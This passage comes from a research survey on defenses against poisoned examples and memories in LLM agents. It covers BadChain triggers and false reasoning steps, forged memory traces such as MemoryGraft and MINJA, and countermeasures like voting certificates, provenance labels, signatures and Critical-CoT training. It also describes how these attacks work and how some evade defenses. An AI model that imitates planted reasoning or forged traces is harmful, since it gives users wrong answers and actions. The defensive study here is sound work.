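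Ren and colleagues also tested ICLShield on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using open models to choose the examples because the commercial ones don't provide embeddings or probabilities. Attack success fell on both classification tasks they used, but it was already below 12% without the defense. They didn't test BadChain on the commercial models.

Careful selection seems to matter less than adding clean examples at all. On film reviews with the small model GPT-Neo 1.3B, attack success was 92.19% with no defense, 43.89% with similarity selection alone, 38.50% with confidence selection alone and 35.97% with both. The paper reports that random selection did 9.20% worse than the full method, which would mean an attack success rate of about 45%. Adding random clean examples would then account for roughly 47 points of the improvement, and the selection procedure for 9.

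Choosing examples by confidence worked slightly better than choosing them by similarity, which is odd given the theory. If the model already answers an example correctly after reading the poisoned demonstrations, the attacker's rule probably gives the right answer there too, so the example is weak evidence against the rule.

A more basic problem is that dilution needs a trusted pool. Mo and colleagues say that developers usually have a little clean data or can make some cheaply, which is reasonable for film reviews. But a developer with enough verified examples for a task could use only those. Dilution makes most sense when the suspect examples contain something the pool lacks, such as this month's work, or when the developer can add to a prompt but can't remove anything from it. An agent that learns from experience would also have to keep the pool separate from the store it writes to.

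Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if it answers its question correctly, because nobody can check every phrase for a possible trigger. The three multiplications by 11 from an earlier section are clean by this standard, even though they teach a shortcut that fails half the time.

### Answering separately and counting votes

All the defenses described so far put the good and bad examples in the same prompt, where one bad example can affect everything the model writes. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer once from each group, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can control the answer from its own group but not the answers from the other groups, because it isn't in their prompts.

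This allows a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, whatever the attacker writes. Suppose an agent retrieves ten solved problems for the question about books on shelves and answers it ten times, using a different solved problem each time. Seven answers are 60 and three are 67. By changing one record, an attacker can move at most one vote from 60 to 67, which reduces the lead by two.

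| Records changed | Votes for 60 | Votes for 67 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The vote tolerates one poisoned record but not two, because two can force a tie. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the general rule for votes among models trained on separate parts of a dataset: a lead of at least 2k + 1 survives any k changes. A lead of 4 is enough for k = 1, which needs 3, but not for k = 2, which needs 5. If the three dissenting answers were split two and one, the lead would be 5 and the vote would tolerate two changed records.

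RobustRAG mostly considers an attacker who adds passages, pushing the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The certificate then counts the votes of the original passages that remain, and the lead must be larger than the number of passages added. If the attacker adds two, eight of the original ten remain. If the two that dropped out had both voted for 67, the count is 7 to 1 for 60 and the result is safe. If both had voted for 60, the count is 5 to 3, and a lead of 2 isn't enough. The rule in the previous paragraph is stricter because it has to hold whichever records the attacker replaces.

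Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences rather than numbers, because the same answer can be worded differently. Two groups might answer "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", which a plain vote would treat as different. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the groups give to each possible next word, so no group can add more than 1 to any word's total.

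On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly and could certify 38%, meaning it could prove those answers would stay correct if a bounded number of passages were malicious. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly and certified none. Many of RobustRAG's uncertified correct answers may also survive real attacks. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

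### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the attacker can't change the outcome, but the outcome may still be wrong. If all ten retrieved records use the shortcut for multiplying by 11, the vote on 78 × 11 could be ten to nothing for 7158 instead of the correct 858, and the wrong answer would receive the strongest possible certificate.

The certificate also gives each record a vote, even if several come from the same source, so a forged trace that the agent has copied twice in its own work gets three votes. Xiang, Wu and colleagues mostly test one malicious passage among ten, because an attacker can rarely take over all the top results of a trusted search engine. But in the AgentPoison tests described earlier, searches of the agent's memory usually returned only poisoned records for triggered questions, and no voting method helps when the attacker controls most of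 the votes.

BadChain poisons four of the eight demonstrations it gives GPT-4 on GSM8K. If the model answered from each demonstration separately, a defender could at best get a four-to-four tie. Voting therefore suits a store with a few bad records among many good ones, but does little to protect a prompt that an attacker has rewritten.

### Ten samples are not ten votes

The majority voting in the BadChain tests takes the most common of ten answers to the same prompt. It offers none of the protection of the vote above, because all ten answers depend on the same demonstrations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote resists tampering when a majority of the voters resist it individually and agree with one another. An attacker who changes one demonstration in a shared prompt might flip all ten votes, which moves the lead by 20 instead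 of the 2 from flipping a single vote.

Voting over samples makes the model's most likely behavior more common, so it can suppress a weak attack but strengthens one that already succeeds more than half the time. If samples are otherwise independent, a false step that appears in 70% of them will appear in at least six out of ten about 85% of the time, while one that appears in 30% will reach six out of ten only about 5% of the time.

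BadChain usually did, which helps explain why voting seldom stopped it. With the phrase trigger on GSM8K, voting raised GPT-3.5's rate of the false step from 77.8% to 85.5%. In one of the exceptions, the symbol trigger with the same model, voting lowered the rate from 79.2% to 67.2%.

Voting also often made the attacker's exact target more common, because it removes arithmetic slips the model makes when carrying out the false step. With the symbol trigger, the target rate rose from 48.9% to 72.7% for PaLM 2 on GSM8K and from 47.1% to 68.9% for GPT-4 on MATH.

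### Cheaper ways to find a majority

RobustRAG's main drawback is that the model has to answer once for every group. Two methods from 2026 look for the majority before the model answers.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compute an embedding for every small combination of the retrieved texts, or for a sample of these combinations. They then find the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations and build the model's context from the one at its center. The method needs more than half of the combinations to be free of poison. Ten texts make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two texts are poisoned, but only 21, less than half, if three are. With groups of three, the method tolerates only one poisoned text, because two leave just 56 of the 120 groups clean.

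With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, PRA-RAG kept attack success on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, to 1% and accuracy at 71%. Its proof limits how far an attack can move the chosen embedding. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because a small move might still change the answer. The paper is also unclear about whether clean and poisoned texts must be separable for the proof to hold. It assumes they are in one place, but says in another that the guarantee holds even if their embeddings are very similar.

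In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each retrieved document changes the internal state of a separate model as it reads the question. They subtract the part of the change that all the documents share, find the center of what is left, and remove the documents that lie far from it. The main model then answers once from the remaining documents. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if the poisoned documents are a minority and their effect on the separate model differs enough from that of the good ones.

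The second condition is doubtful for worked solutions. A document that names the wrong singer for a song contradicts the other documents. A BadChain demonstration, however, is a correct solution with one extra line, which may not stand out because solutions to different problems already differ in most of their numbers. Quan and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, so their results don't show whether it would detect the extra line.

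*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that a search engine ranks highly or rates as reliable, and it also comes with a proof. Xiang, Wu and colleagues chose not to use rank because attackers can manipulate it. Either choice is defensible for web search. But in an agent's memory, rank usually measures only how closely a record resembles the new request, and AgentPoison's trigger is designed to put the attacker's records at the top.

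### When one example is too weak to vote

Voting over separate answers is useful only if each answer is likely to be right. One passage that names the highest mountain is enough for a model to answer a question about it, but one worked solution may not teach the model a method. In the base-9 addition tests described earlier, GPT-3.5 was right about a quarter of the time with one clean demonstration and half the time with five. Ten votes, each based on one demonstration, would therefore include two or three correct answers, and the rest would probably be different wrong numbers. If three votes are correct and the other seven all differ, the right answer leads by two, and a single poisoned record could erase that lead by switching a correct vote to one of the other answers.

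Larger groups produce better votes but fewer of them. Ten demonstrations in groups of five give two votes, and one poisoned demonstration can cause a tie. Groups of two give five votes, and a four-to-one result would tolerate one poisoned demonstration, but only if two demonstrations are enough to teach the task. Xiang, Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for retrieved passages. Putting everything in a single group is ordinary retrieval with no protection.

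A strong model can answer most GSM8K questions without demonstrations, so its votes would be reliable, but the developer could then leave the demonstrations out. Voting is most useful when the model lacks information that a single example can convey, such as a company's rule for rounding prices.

Voting is also difficult for agents that take actions. Ten runs of the sales report would produce ten different files, and the voting step would need a way to tell which differences matter. Ghitu and Wicker point out that in generated text, a change to one word affects every word after it, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. An agent can also take actions during a run that a later vote can't undo, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file. A developer could have the agent propose its next step from each trace separately and vote on the proposals before acting, but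 with ten traces this would take ten model calls per step.

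## Tracking where examples came from

A vote over retrieved traces does not account for who wrote them, so an attacker who plants six of ten retrieved traces gets six votes. To discount those votes, a defender needs provenance, which is a record of who or what produced each trace and how it reached the store.

Provenance can answer four different questions. In the earlier sales-report example, the office agent copied a forged trace that skipped the check for duplicate rows. If the forgery came from an outsider's file, the answers for the agent's own trace are:

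| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The agent |
| Has anyone changed it since? | No |
| What did the agent derive it from? | The user's request, this month's data and a trace from an outsider's file |
| What may it influence? | Whatever the system's rules allow |

A check of authorship and later changes would approve this trace, because only its derivation reveals the outsider.

Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish a system's permission to store an item from the item's authority to influence a later action. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. Siu and colleagues draw such permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from one source to another means the first may access or influence the second. For example, a user would have an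 arrow to their own calendar but not to a colleague's.

### Signing successful traces

Srivastava and He propose digital signatures as a defense against MemoryGraft, their attack with forged records of success. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The scheme has six steps:

1. The agent carries out a request q and produces a trace R.
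2. The environment checks that the task succeeded.
3. The agent joins the two texts and computes a hash, H(q ‖ R), a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
4. It signs the fingerprint with a private key held in protected hardware: σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K_priv).
5. It stores q, R and σ together.
6. When a later search returns the record, the agent checks σ with the public key. It drops any record that fails before building the prompt.

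An outsider who writes a record into the store can't sign it, and changing a signed record makes its signature invalid. Srivastava and He did not test the scheme, so there are no figures for how many attacks it would stop or how many useful records it would discard. In their experiment, it would have discarded all 110 records from the attacker's document, including the 100 harmless ones. A company that wants its agent to learn from examples written by staff would have to give those staff a signing key too.

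The signing function also needs protection. MemoryGraft gets the agent to run code from a document, and if that code could call the signing function, it could get forged records signed without access to the private key. Signatures on individual records also don't reveal deletions. If an attacker removed the solution for 78 × 11, every remaining record would still have a valid signature.

### Are signatures enough?

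The case for relying on signatures alone has four premises:

- Only the agent can produce a valid signature.
- The agent signs only traces of tasks that it carried out and the environment validated.
- Retrieval drops every record without a valid signature.
- A trace that passed validation is a safe example for later tasks.

If all four are true, the agent can safely imitate every trace it retrieves. Careful engineering could ensure the first three. The fourth concerns the quality of the trace, which a signature does not establish.

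The scheme blocks a forged sales report that somebody pastes into the store. The report has no valid signature, so the agent never receives it as an example.

MINJA is harder to defend against, because its attacker asks ordinary questions that lead the agent to write the false trace itself. Strict validation might detect that the answer concerns the wrong patient, but the medical agent in those experiments saved every run, so under that policy it would sign the false trace too. Even a strict check of results can miss a bad method. For example, if the agent skips the check for duplicates in a month that has none, the result is still correct.

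The agent would also be right to sign the three multiplications by 11, even though they are misleading. Rules drawn from genuine traces can do serious harm. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026), a defense learned an over-broad rule from one real attack, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 100% to 36%.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to checking the origin of skills. A poisoned skill comes from the authorized skill builder, so it would pass the check. Signatures protect a store against people who can write to it directly, but not against people who can influence what the agent writes.

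### Carrying the lowest trust level forward

The natural reply is to track the sources behind a trace as well as its last author. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, do this in a system called PPMF. The platform labels each source with one of six trust levels, which in rising order are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model that writes memories can't change these labels. Each claim in a memory then follows one rule:

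> authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

In the sales example, the shortcut came from an outside file, so it keeps the label "external" even though the agent wrote the trace. If a trusted tool reads a web page, the tool's output is also external. A claim can get a more trusted label only through a recorded event, such as the user confirming that action on that target.

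Before the agent uses a tool, PPMF compares the authority of the relevant claims with the risk of the action. External claims are enough to allow reading data. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need a user's confirmation.

In the main tests, PPMF blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and allowed every legitimate one. Without a defense, 93.3% of attacks succeeded in one set of 30. But the perfect scores follow almost directly from the test design, because only the legitimate actions came with a recorded confirmation, which is exactly what the gate checked for.

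The tests with damaged labels are more useful to a developer. When 20% of the provenance was missing, still no attack succeeded, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell to 81.4%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, which is about the rate you would expect if most forged confirmations let an attack through.

In its current form, PPMF would not stop MINJA. The attacker is a user, so the false claim might count as user history, and PPMF lets even external claims support a read, such as looking up the wrong patient. A system could record which account each claim came from and keep one user's unconfirmed claims out of another user's tasks, as in Siu and colleagues' graph. However, this would limit how much users can learn from one another, which is the purpose of a shared store. Xu and colleagues did not test shared stores.

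A forged trace can also do harm by leaving out a step, such as the check for duplicates. Skipping that check involves no purchase or password, so a gate on risky actions has nothing to block. A demonstration's low trust level therefore has to affect whether the agent imitates it at all.

### When a summary loses the source

Source labels help only if they remain correct after the text is rewritten. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the memory writer saves this as the user's own workflow. With one small Qwen model, this kind of mislabeling happened in 99.0% of attack cases, although only 8.3% led to the harmful action. A developer who counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the altered memories.

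Zhan and colleagues measured this loss with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench, which contains 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair have the same claim and the same later task. In one, the user states the claim, and in the other, it comes from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as a third-party report. The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories kept the claim but lost the limits on its use. The other combination avoided this only because it saved none of the unauthorized claims.

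On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, saved 17.8% without the necessary limits and saved 8.2% with them, so they appeared safe mostly because they left claims out.

Zhan and colleagues then gave the memories directly to seven models and varied the information about where the memories came from. The table shows how often the models took the action when the source did not authorize it and when it did.

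| Source information | Unauthorized actions | Legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source mentioned in the memory's text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| General warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Every memory given the lowest label in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Correct label for each memory | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Correct label and source mentioned in the text | 2.7% | 53.9% |

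Applying the lowest trust label to everything blocked useful actions as thoroughly as harmful ones. An agent that read one web page while preparing a report would trust the user's instructions no more than web text. The lowest-trust rule therefore has to be applied to each claim separately, as in PPMF, and this requires knowing which source supports which claim.

A model can supply that link while the conversation is still available. In the full pipeline, one model picked the message that best supported each new memory, and a fixed rule labeled the memory according to the sender's role. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while legitimate actions rose from 139 to 140. But these memories were mostly short facts and rules. Each step of a long trace may come from a different source, so one supporting message would not be enough to label the trace.

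A label in the prompt also works only if the model acts on it. GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions when the memories had correct labels but did not mention their source. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested labels on malicious messages between agents. When a strong warning marked a message as untrusted, the share of attacks that the model failed to refuse fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. The benefit shrank when a forged header made the message seem to come from the user. Memories of past successes made models less likely to refuse, and the content of these memories had a larger effect than any change to the labels. MemoryGraft plants memories of this kind, which is a good reason to enforce labels in code, as PPMF does.

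Source information can also be lost without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar lessons and rebuilt their records from a fixed list of fields. This dropped any field not on the list, including the count of past cases supporting each lesson. In a separate bug, the system counted a case twice if the language model repeated the case's number. The developers now compare total support before and after each merge, and an automatic test checks that no support has been lost.

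Long sessions create a similar problem even for agents with no memory store, because the agent has to summarize earlier text to make room for more. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory system can refuse to save an item, but an agent summarizing a session has to process all of it. Dropping everything suspicious would lose part of the current task, so the summary needs to carry labels.

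### Preferring trusted records

A less strict use of provenance is to rank trusted records higher in search results. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, a memory system from the author's company. Adding 360 plain false statements, about 1.2% of the store, cut accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's default trust ranking raised accuracy only to 31.7%.

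This happens because the default score gives similarity a weight of 0.60 and trust a weight of only 0.15. An ordinary record has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0, so the ordinary record gains 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An untrusted record can make that up by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false statements reused the questions' wording and were 0.32 more similar than the real evidence, which was more than enough to make up the difference.

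Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the margin from 0.175 to 0.544. The result depended on what else was untrusted:

| Untrusted material in the store | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False statements and irrelevant harmless conversation | 31.7% | 70.0% |
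| The genuine evidence, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates how well the ranking protects against poisoning, because the ranking also removed harmless text that distracted from the answer. In the last row, it excluded every piece of evidence for all 120 questions. An agent that learns mainly from web pages or other people's traces could lose most of its useful material this way.

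Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well in these conditions. Only two weights were tested, so an intermediate one might do better, but any fixed weight involves the same trade-off. The proposed alternative is to cap how many untrusted records a search may return, though nobody has built this yet. A cap would also help with voting. If an agent retrieves ten traces and admits at most two untrusted ones, an attacker who can write only through untrusted channels gets at most two votes.

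### Independent support and fake accounts

A system that learns from many users can require several of them to support a lesson. Chen, Jiang and colleagues piloted this kind of check against PoisonedEvolution, their attack on shared skills. A pattern needs support from three users and three distinct clusters of traces, no contributor may dominate, and heavily overlapping text counts against the pattern.

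The gate blocked all 25 poisoned patterns from a single cluster and accepted the test's one legitimate pattern, which came from five varied sessions. One legitimate pattern is too few to estimate how much useful learning the gate would block. For example, if only one accountant knows a good way to handle an unusual tax form, the gate would reject that method however well it works.

The pilot also assumed that the system had already grouped related traces correctly. An attacker could try to get past the gate by submitting each trace from a different account and varying the wording. Chen, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated fake accounts may pass as independent users.

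*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. The system sets an item's authority by its origin when it first enters memory, and rewriting the item can't raise that authority. Independent corroboration can, but repeated untrusted items don't count and no item can corroborate itself. This would stop an attack from many fake accounts if the system treats them all as untrusted. But on a public service where every user is untrusted, a good lesson might never gain authority unless staff review it.

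Trust scores are instead based on a contributor's past behavior. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent that writes to a shared store a score that rises with consistent behavior and falls with contradictions, flagged content or sudden bursts of writing. The system blocks agents whose score falls below 0.3. In simulations, honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95, and an agent that wrote false records from the start ended at 0.05.

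Another simulated agent behaved well for 100 operations, then wrote contradictory records for the next 100 and ended with a score of 0.249. If each bad record counted equally, the agent would have written about three-quarters of them before its score fell below 0.3. New agents started at 0.667, so a blocked attacker who could register under a new name could write again at once. An honest agent that copies a false claim from a web page may also lose score, because it wrote the record. A consistent, plausible trace that teaches a bad habit may not lower anyone's score.

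### Quarantine and rollback by source

Provenance is also useful after an attack succeeds. SuperLocalMemory records which agent created each memory, how the agent connected, its trust score at the time and every later change. If an agent turns out to be malicious, an administrator can isolate everything it wrote. To find what other agents learned from those memories, the administrator also needs links from each memory to the memories it was based on.

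With such links, the administrator would clean up the forged sales trace by starting at the outsider's file and following the links to the agent's copies, any skill built from them and the work that followed that skill. The administrator would set all of it aside without deleting it. The system could then restore the last skill version from before the attack and rebuild from the remaining traces. Following the links matters because in Shang and colleagues' experiment, deleting only the harmful skills recovered less of the lost performance than also deleting the skills written with them in view.

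Deciding what counts as a descendant is the hard part. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that unsafe influence can survive rewording, so a search for copied text would miss some of it. Recording every item in the prompt each time the agent writes a trace is more reliable, but it also counts items the agent ignored. Once an agent loads a bad skill for every sales report, all its later sales traces become suspect, including many with nothing wrong in them.

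Those traces can also be mistaken for independent support for the skill. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that systems record skill versions and try tasks without the suspect skill, to distinguish new evidence from the skill's own effects. They have not tested this proposal. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what agents derive from bad records, or on whether the repair lasts once learning resumes.

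## Training models to question their examples

Source labels help only a defender who controls what enters the prompt. In BadChain's setting, the attacker controls the whole prompt and can remove or forge any label. A defender who can retrain the model can instead teach it to check worked examples before copying them.

### Clean training has nothing to repair

The usual remedy for a model with a backdoor is clean fine-tuning, which means training it further on correct examples in the hope of overwriting the link between the trigger and the bad behavior. Fendley and colleagues call an attack's ability to survive clean fine-tuning "persistence." BadChain puts no such link in the model's weights, so clean fine-tuning has nothing to overwrite.

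Truong and Le, in *Critical-CoT*, tried clean fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-20B. The share of responses with the false step rose from 86.7% to 90.1% on GSM8K, by 2.2 points on CSQA, and by 0.6 points on MATH. They suggest that the clean training data resembled the poisoned demonstrations, which are ordinary worked solutions apart from one line. The increases are small, so chance may explain part of them, but there is no sign that the training helped.

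### How Critical-CoT trains a model

Truong and Le build each training example from two problems in a set such as GSM8K. They add a trigger and a false step to the first to make a poisoned demonstration, and add the same trigger to the second, which becomes the question. They then give both to a clean helper model, Qwen3, and instruct it to look for any step that the problem doesn't require or that depends on a particular phrase. The helper identifies the false step and the trigger, then solves the question without them.

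They then delete the instruction and keep the poisoned prompt and the helper's response as a training pair, so that the protected model learns to give the warning without being told to. In the earlier example about eggs and shelves, the response would contain a warning that nothing in the egg problem calls for adding one per tray, followed by the calculation 7 × 9 − 3 = 60.

The training data included about 50 triggers, among them symbols, odd phrases and everyday phrases, though 10 to 20 would have been enough. Half of the examples are clean prompts with normal answers. Another set has a trigger in the question but no demonstrations, to protect against backdoors in the model's weights.

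The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the responses in the training data. It minimizes this loss:

> L_SFT(θ) = E[−log P_θ(y_def | x_b)] + λ · E[−log P_θ(y_c | x_c)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x_b is a poisoned prompt, and y_def is the response that warns and then answers. Similarly, x_c is a clean prompt and y_c is its normal answer. E is the average over the examples, and λ sets how much the clean examples count. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the wanted responses.

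The second stage is direct preference optimization, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt. For a poisoned prompt, the worse response obeys the false step. For a clean prompt, the worse response raises a false alarm. The loss is

> L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))]

Δ⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the better response is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference model. Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the worse response. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss separates the two responses.

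If the model starts out identical to the reference, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are both zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one. Then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

### Results on the attacks it trained for

After both stages, the false step appeared in fewer than 1% of responses for each of three models on GSM8K, CSQA and MATH. The table gives the GSM8K results before and after training.

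| Model | False step appears | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.9% → 0.42% | 9.7% → 92.2% | 93.9% → 91.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 83.7% → 0.58% | 8.1% → 41.8% | 43.4% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% → 0.51% | 7.8% → 95.9% | 97.5% → 96.8% |

No filter or shuffling method in the same paper comes close to this combination of low attack success and high clean accuracy. About 1,000 training examples were enough, and adding more helped little.

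The training also carried over between kinds of task. Models trained on arithmetic and tested on multiple-choice questions, or the reverse, named the false step in 90–97% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B answered 86.2% of attacked CSQA questions correctly after training only on arithmetic, and 86.5% after training on CSQA itself.

When the backdoor was in GPT-OSS-20B's weights, the training reduced the share of GSM8K responses containing the false step from 97.9% to 0.6%. Accuracy recovered only to 72.4% because the attacker's training had already damaged the model's reasoning.

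### What each stage contributes

Truong and Le also tested each stage alone on GPT-OSS-20B:

| Training | False step named | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on clean questions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Supervised only | 92.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Preference only | 24.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Both | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

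Supervised training alone made the model so likely to treat its examples as faulty that it did better on attacked questions than on clean ones. Adding the preference stage fixed this.

The third row is more surprising. With preference training alone, the model named the false step in only a quarter of cases, yet it answered almost as many attacked questions correctly as with both stages. At most 8.3% of its answers can have been the attacker's. The model had apparently learned to leave out the false step without mentioning it. The supervised stage might therefore be unnecessary for a developer who only wants correct answers, but an operator who wants the model to report attacks would need it.

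### Most alarms will be false

Poisoned prompts are probably rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 1.0% would make most alarms false. If one prompt in 10,000 is poisoned, a million prompts include 100 poisoned ones, and the model flags about 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean prompts, or 9,999, so about 99% of the alarms are false.

If one prompt in 100 were poisoned, about half of the alarms would be real. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be real where an attack is already likely, such as in a data store that strangers can write to.

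Truong and Le reply that a false alarm does no harm, because the model ignores the suspicious phrase and then answers as usual. The phrase might be a typo or "in your opinion", neither of which affects a sum. One of their examples uses a version of the defense that relies on instructions instead of training. The model flags the words "For Christmas" in a problem about toys but still gives the right number.

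The reply works for filler, but some unusual phrases affect the answer. If the model dismissed "before tax" as a trigger, it would get the price wrong. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the clean questions that the model flagged, which would show how often this happens. It also attributes the 76.5% accuracy after supervised training alone to over-caution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that false alarms are harmless. Even a false alarm that doesn't change the answer takes time if a person has to investigate it.

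### New triggers, familiar false steps

It's unclear how new the triggers in Truong and Le's tests were to the model. They describe the triggers as unseen, but the symbol and the phrase used in the main tests both appear among their examples of training triggers. An everyday phrase was about as ineffective as those two triggers, producing the false step in 0.45% of responses, but they also mention that phrase as one the defense teaches the model to treat as filler.

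The false steps were familiar, since training and testing both used BadChain's multiplication and letter shift. The transfer between tasks shows that the model learned more than one operation. In every case, though, the question contained a trigger, and its correct solution was followed by an unexplained extra step.

A forged sales report that leaves out the check for duplicates has no extra step to find, and the three multiplications by 11 contain no false step. Neither example needs a trigger. Truong and Le acknowledge that they did not study triggers based on meaning, such as a question's topic.

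They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defense, so Critical-CoT's figures of under 1% all come from fixed attacks. An attacker who knew about it might give the false step a plausible business reason to make it look less arbitrary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that several trained defenses against other prompt attacks offered essentially no protection once attackers adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses on one small Qwen model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

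Another worry, raised by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *TraceGuard*, is that supervised training can teach a model to associate certain phrases with invalid reasoning without teaching it to check the logic. They instead leave the main model unchanged and train a small separate model to judge whether each step follows from the problem and the previous steps. If this checker sees the demonstrations, it may accept a planted rule, and if it doesn't, it may reject a rule the developer wants, such as the shop's rounding of prices.

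### Rewards instead of examples

Xue and colleagues tried to train the same kind of caution with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training favors those that earn a high reward. Their method, Thought Purity, rewards the model for a correct final answer in the right format. It gives a separate reward for marking suspicious input with a warning tag and putting tags around the false step.

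The gains were much smaller than Critical-CoT's. The table shows how often the false step appeared on GSM8K, with four of eight demonstrations poisoned.

| Model | No training | Reward for correct answers only | Thought Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 29.4% | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.8% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% |

Across these models and four tasks, Thought Purity lowered the rate in 11 of 12 combinations, but by less than four points in eight of those 11. Rewarding only correct answers raised the rate in nine of the 12. Xue and colleagues also found that small changes in the training settings could change the results, so a difference of two or three points may not be reliable.

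The largest improvement was for Llama on StrategyQA, from 68.5% to 22.8%, but Llama's accuracy on those attacked yes-or-no questions rose only from 41.0% to 50.5%, about what guessing would give.

The results were probably weak in part because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that a model already produces at least occasionally. Xue and colleagues rarely saw a response that gave a warning and left out the false step entirely. Critical-CoT avoids this problem by providing written examples of the desired response. However, the two methods used different models, and nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

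### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Most of its theory for in-context learning concerns simplified models and small changes to numbers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) lets the attacker shift each of the last few examples by a vector of bounded length. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) keeps the demonstrations clean and perturbs the question instead. Neither setting covers BadChain, in which the attacker adds a whole line of reasoning.

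*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) reports the closest practical test. A small Qwen model first solves a GSM8K problem. It then receives misleading text, which may contain a false line of reasoning, a supposedly verified answer or an order to ignore its earlier work. The text arrives as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Attack success is the share of problems the model solved at first but got wrong afterward.

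The model is rewarded for keeping a correct answer when the new evidence is false and for correcting a wrong answer when the evidence is true, so it can't score well by ignoring everything it reads. The training also encourages the model to return to its earlier reasoning steps when those were correct.

Training on attacks in retrieved documents cut their success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%, while rewarding only correct answers cut it to 21.3%. Reworded versions of the same attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time. Mishra and colleagues also tested a kind of adaptive attack, written with the defense in mind, which succeeded 23.8% of the time, roughly four times the 6.1% rate.

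The protection also depended on the format of the text. About 26% of attacks in tool outputs and agent messages still succeeded against the model trained on retrieved documents. An agent reads past traces in yet another format, so developers can't assume that the training would work there too.

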